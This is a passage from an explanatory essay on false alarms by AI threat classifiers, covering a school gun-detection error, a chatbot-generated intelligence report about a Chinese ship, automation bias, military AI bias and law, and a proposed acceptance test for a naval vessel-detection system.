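If that is right, the hand's position could be a shortcut, since people holding phones or snacks can position their hands much as people holding guns do. Testing this would require changing the hand's position while keeping the object the same, then changing the object while keeping the hand's position the same. Nobody has published that test, so the cause of this false alarm has not been established.

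The inspector general also found that the software "did not show any bias", because it doesn't consider a person's race or gender. That reasoning is weak, because a classifier can make more mistakes about one group without receiving the group as an input, as the X-ray networks did with men and women. Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. To find out whether it did, an investigator would need to compare the rates of false alarms for students of different skin tones under similar lighting.

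#### How often it is wrong

Fewer than 1 per cent of the thousands of alerts Omnilert has sent since 2023 required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* concludes from this that 99 per cent were false positives. That overstates the share if some alerts showed real guns that needed no police response, such as an officer's own. But according to the complaint, the alert about Allen had a confidence rating of 90 per cent. If that number were the probability of a dangerous gun, far more than 1 per cent of such alerts should need the police.

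The students' lawyer claims that the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras that the inspector general counted, that would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. Students so rarely carry guns that even this rate can make almost every alert false.

### The Chinese cargo ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story based on anonymous sources, describes a chatbot error during the war with Iran. In spring 2026, a US intelligence report stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence. They called off the operation after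 finding that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a cargo manifest, and it combined public information with intercepted communications to produce an invented conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard format of an intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* explains that decision-makers are used to trusting documents in that format. The incident is relevant here because several people read the report before anyone checked what it was based on. However, it did not involve an image classifier, and the language model's error did not necessarily come from a learned shortcut.

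The check that caught the error went back to the underlying intelligence. A second reader who saw only the finished report would have had no reason to doubt it. The check also came late, and apparently not because any rule required it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that similar errors had happened before and that the services have no common guidelines for catching them. For a vessel classifier, the equivalent of the underlying intelligence is the original video, the radar track and the AIS record. A reviewer who receives only a cropped picture labelled "pirate" would likewise have no reason to doubt the label.

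### Automation bias

People tend to accept a machine's advice even when they can see better evidence. Psychologists call this *automation bias*. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), using a simulated flight task. Student volunteers watched instruments that were always right. Some also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. The researchers told them that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

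When the computer failed to mention an event, volunteers using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those working without it. When it gave wrong advice that the instruments contradicted, volunteers followed it about 65 per cent of the time. The volunteers were students in a laboratory rather than trained watchkeepers, so the percentages may not apply on a ship's bridge. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because the aid made people worse at a task they could do well alone.

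Automation bias might explain why Omnilert's monitoring team confirmed the picture of Allen, though an ambiguous picture would explain it too. ZeroEyes's similar system in Florida sends images of possible weapons to human analysts before it notifies a school. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the school still went into lockdown over a clarinet. In the Chinese ship case, CNN's sources thought young analysts in particular trusted the tools too readily, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*.

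### Is a human decision enough?

Omnilert has responded to the lawsuit by saying that its system worked as designed. It sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, and those people cancelled the alert. By this argument, a false alarm takes up a couple of minutes of someone's attention and leads to harm only if people ignore the procedure. The argument is partly convincing. The county's reviewers judged the alert correctly, and 12 alerts a day at two minutes each would take them less than half an hour, so too many alarms can't explain what happened at Kenwood.

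The argument for relying on human checks is much weaker when a system produces thousands of alarms. The size rule raised 80,003 alarms on the invented coast, of which 19 were correct. At two minutes each, checking them would take about 2,700 hours. Even if reviewers wrongly confirmed only 1 per cent of the false alarms, they would confirm about 800 harmless boats, along with at most 19 pirates. A commander who acted only on confirmed alarms would be wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

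Reviewers may also start to miss real threats. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, in a task much like baggage screening. The searchers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Someone who has cancelled 4,000 alarms in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and will probably look at it less carefully.

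Human review can work as a safeguard if the alarms are few enough to examine properly and the reviewer has evidence that the classifier didn't use. A requirement for "a human in the loop" guarantees neither. One of CNN's sources, quoted in Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, complained that there was "no real guidance" on how that human would prevent civilian casualties. In the Enrica Lexie case, people made every decision and still mistook a fishing boat for a pirate vessel.

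### What "bias" means in military AI

Policy papers usually discuss these errors as bias. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a background paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguish a neutral sense of the word from a moral one. In the neutral sense, a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London, while in the moral sense, a biased system treats some groups of people unfairly. They suggest that states adopt an account based on the moral sense, in which a system's skewed performance leads to unjustifiably different behaviour depending on social characteristics such as race, gender and class.

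If a classifier learns that small boats are pirates, its errors would differ by class and nationality, because people in small open boats, unlike those in large ones, are often poor fishermen. It isn't obvious that this association would qualify as bias, since a boat's length is not a social characteristic, and a navy that looked only for racial or gender bias could easily miss it.

Blanchard and Bruun group sources of bias into three categories, and the pirate classifier could be affected by all of them. Bias in society affects which boats patrols stop and photograph. Bias in data processing and development would include labelling pictures with AIS data, which leaves out most skiffs. Bias in use arises when people apply a system in a setting its developers didn't anticipate, such as a crowded coast.

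In a 2025 post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Bruun and Bo, both of SIPRI, describe two ways bias can harm civilians. The post gives their own view, not the ICRC's. A system may mistake civilians for threats, for example by treating prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy when migrant workers commonly use them, or by classifying a group of armed men as fighters when they are hunting. It may also fail to detect civilians, such as people in wheelchairs, because they are missing from the training data. Labelling a skiff "empty sea" would be an error of the second kind, and reviewing only false alarms would not reveal it.

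They consider it nearly impossible to remove every bias, and recommend representative data and human judgement instead. The drawback of representative data, they point out, is that collecting more data about a local population means watching it more closely.

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In May 2021, the ICRC asked states to ban those that target people or whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest, for example to places without civilians. Bruun and Bo would similarly limit autonomous weapons to clearly identifiable military objects away from civilians, because a user may not be able to check a target once the weapon is active. These limits would rule out using such a weapon against a skiff off a fishing village, which is neither clearly military nor away from civilians.

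### What the law asks before anyone uses force

In an armed conflict, the principle of *distinction* allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives. *Precautions* requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is one of these. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, though it accepts distinction and precautions as binding. Bruun and Bo argue that forces risk violating both principles if they rely on overly general target profiles without verifying targets, and that reducing bias may therefore be a legal duty. They find it less clear whether the ban on discriminating by race, religion or sex applies to the choice of targets.

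The people who plan and carry out an attack must verify the target as far as is feasible, and a classifier's threat label does not count as verification. If a drone could fly over the boat in ten minutes, they must send it even when the threat score is 90 per cent.

Piracy is normally a crime, not an act of war, so stricter rules apply to most of the situations in the invented example. In the *M/V Saiga (No. 2)* case (1999), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that officers enforcing the law at sea must avoid force as far as possible, and may otherwise use only what is reasonable and necessary. Under Article 110 of the Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign vessel on the high seas on suspicion of piracy only if there is reasonable ground for the suspicion. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the vessel did nothing to justify it, the owner is due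 compensation. A boat's small size is hardly a reasonable ground when a small boat has a 0.024 per cent chance of being a pirate.

### What weapons policy and the EU AI Act require

The main American policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. It requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to show that they work as intended against opponents who adapt and that they minimise unintended engagements. If a weapon later changes, including through machine learning, it must be tested again. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

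The directive sets no maximum false alarm rate and doesn't require results by type of civilian vessel. As Blanchard and Bruun note, it does commit the department to "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias", but a developer could meet the testing requirements with a good average. It also covers only weapon systems. Software that identifies targets for a ship's gun would count as part of one. A shore camera that only sends alerts to a patrol office probably would not, and neither would a chatbot that helps write intelligence reports. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy to speed up its use of AI, so a developer should check for a later edition of the directive before relying on the 2023 text.

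The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is in force but excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A navy's pirate detector would therefore be exempt. If a coastguard used the same software to police fishing or borders, the exemption would not cover that use.

That does not make the software "high-risk", the category to which the Act attaches most of its duties. The border-control entries in that category cover systems that detect or identify people, or assess the risk a person poses. A program that counts the people aboard a migrant boat could fall under them, but one that only tells trawlers from tankers probably would not. Providers of high-risk systems have to examine their data for bias, keep logs, and design the system so that its overseers stay aware of automation bias, a term used in the Act. Those duties do not apply yet. The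 law therefore has very few rules on how many harmless boats a threat classifier at sea may flag, although it has many on the final decision.

### An acceptance test for a vessel system

A navy can write the missing requirement into its contract. The numbers below are for the invented coast, and another navy would have to set its own.

#### Descriptions in place of "pirate"

The system should report what the vessel is and what it is doing. A picture can't show whether a crew intends piracy, but a watchkeeper can check each of the following.

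| Output | How to check it | Should it change if an editor enlarges the boat in the picture? |
|---|---|---|
| **Open motorboat** | Look at the picture | No |
| **7 to 9 metres long** | Compare with the radar range | Yes |
| **Four people visible** | Count them | No |
| **Possible ladder on the left side** | Zoom in or use binoculars | No |
| **Closing at 22 knots, 1.5 nautical miles away** | Look at the radar track | No |
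| **No AIS signal** | Look at the receiver | No |

The navy itself writes the alarm rule, such as "any vessel closing on a merchant ship at more than 20 knots within two nautical miles". Officers can read such a rule, argue about it and change it for a different coast, which they can't do with the weights inside a neural network.

A description takes longer to read than a one-word label. The boat in the table would arrive in about four minutes, and a tired watchkeeper may prefer one word to six lines. The system can still sound an alarm and put the most urgent vessel at the top of the screen without asserting anything about the crew's intentions. A more serious problem is that people will decide for themselves that a crew are pirates, as the marines on the Enrica Lexie did without any software. Descriptions therefore have to be accompanied by orders on what to check before anyone fires.

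#### A ceiling for benign small craft

Suppose the patrols can properly investigate 400 false alarms for every 80,000 benign small craft that pass. The highest acceptable false alarm rate is then 0.5 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the system stays below this limit, the navy could test it on 1,600 different benign small craft in each region and accept no more than three false alarms. A system with a true rate of 0.1 per cent would pass about 92 per cent of the time, but one with a rate of 0.25 per cent would pass only about 43 per cent of the time, so the developer has a reason to get the rate well below the limit.

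Every region has to pass separately. If 1,500 of the craft came from one region and caused no false alarms, while 100 came from another and caused three, the pooled result would pass even though the second region's false alarm rate was 3 per cent. The 1,600 craft also have to be separate boats, not frames of the same few skiffs.

An alarm based only on visible boarding gear would exceed the contract's limit on false alarms, because 1 per cent of benign small craft on the invented coast carry some. The navy would have to pay for more patrols, or have the system mention a ladder in its description but require a second sign before sounding the alarm. A system that never raised an alarm would meet the limit, so the contract also needs a minimum detection rate, measured on staged approaches by both small and large boats.

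#### The size swap

The second test resizes each vessel in the picture, with the control edits described for the ship classifiers. When the system outputs descriptions, resizing should change the estimated length but not whether it reports a ladder or how many people it counts. The alarm should also stay the same, unless the navy has deliberately included length in the rule.

The navy could require that resizing change the alarm on a share of vessels less than 5 percentage points above the control's, even after adding the margin of error. In a test of 400 vessels, a difference of 1 point with a margin of about 2 points would pass. The camera shortcut still needs its own test.

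#### Logged overrides

For every alarm, the system should record what the alarm showed, who reviewed it, what they decided and what the vessel turned out to be. A cancellation should replace the original alert on every screen and phone, so that anyone who opens the old picture sees that a reviewer has rejected it. Anyone who still wants to act should first have to speak to that reviewer and enter a reason. At Kenwood, the principal's report went outside the alert system, so such a rule could not have stopped it. The patrol office should therefore also refuse any request that doesn't cite a live alarm or a fresh sighting.

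The navy can also use the log to check its reviewers. Airport screening systems insert pictures of fake weapons among the real bags, which keeps screeners alert and shows how many they miss. The navy could do the same with recorded approaches, both hostile and harmless, as long as the system reveals the test before anyone sends a boat. If reviewers confirm the harmless ones, they are trusting the alarm too much. If they cancel the hostile ones, the alarms have probably become too frequent, and the navy should lower the ceiling.

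The navy should repeat all these tests whenever the software, the cameras or the patrol area changes.
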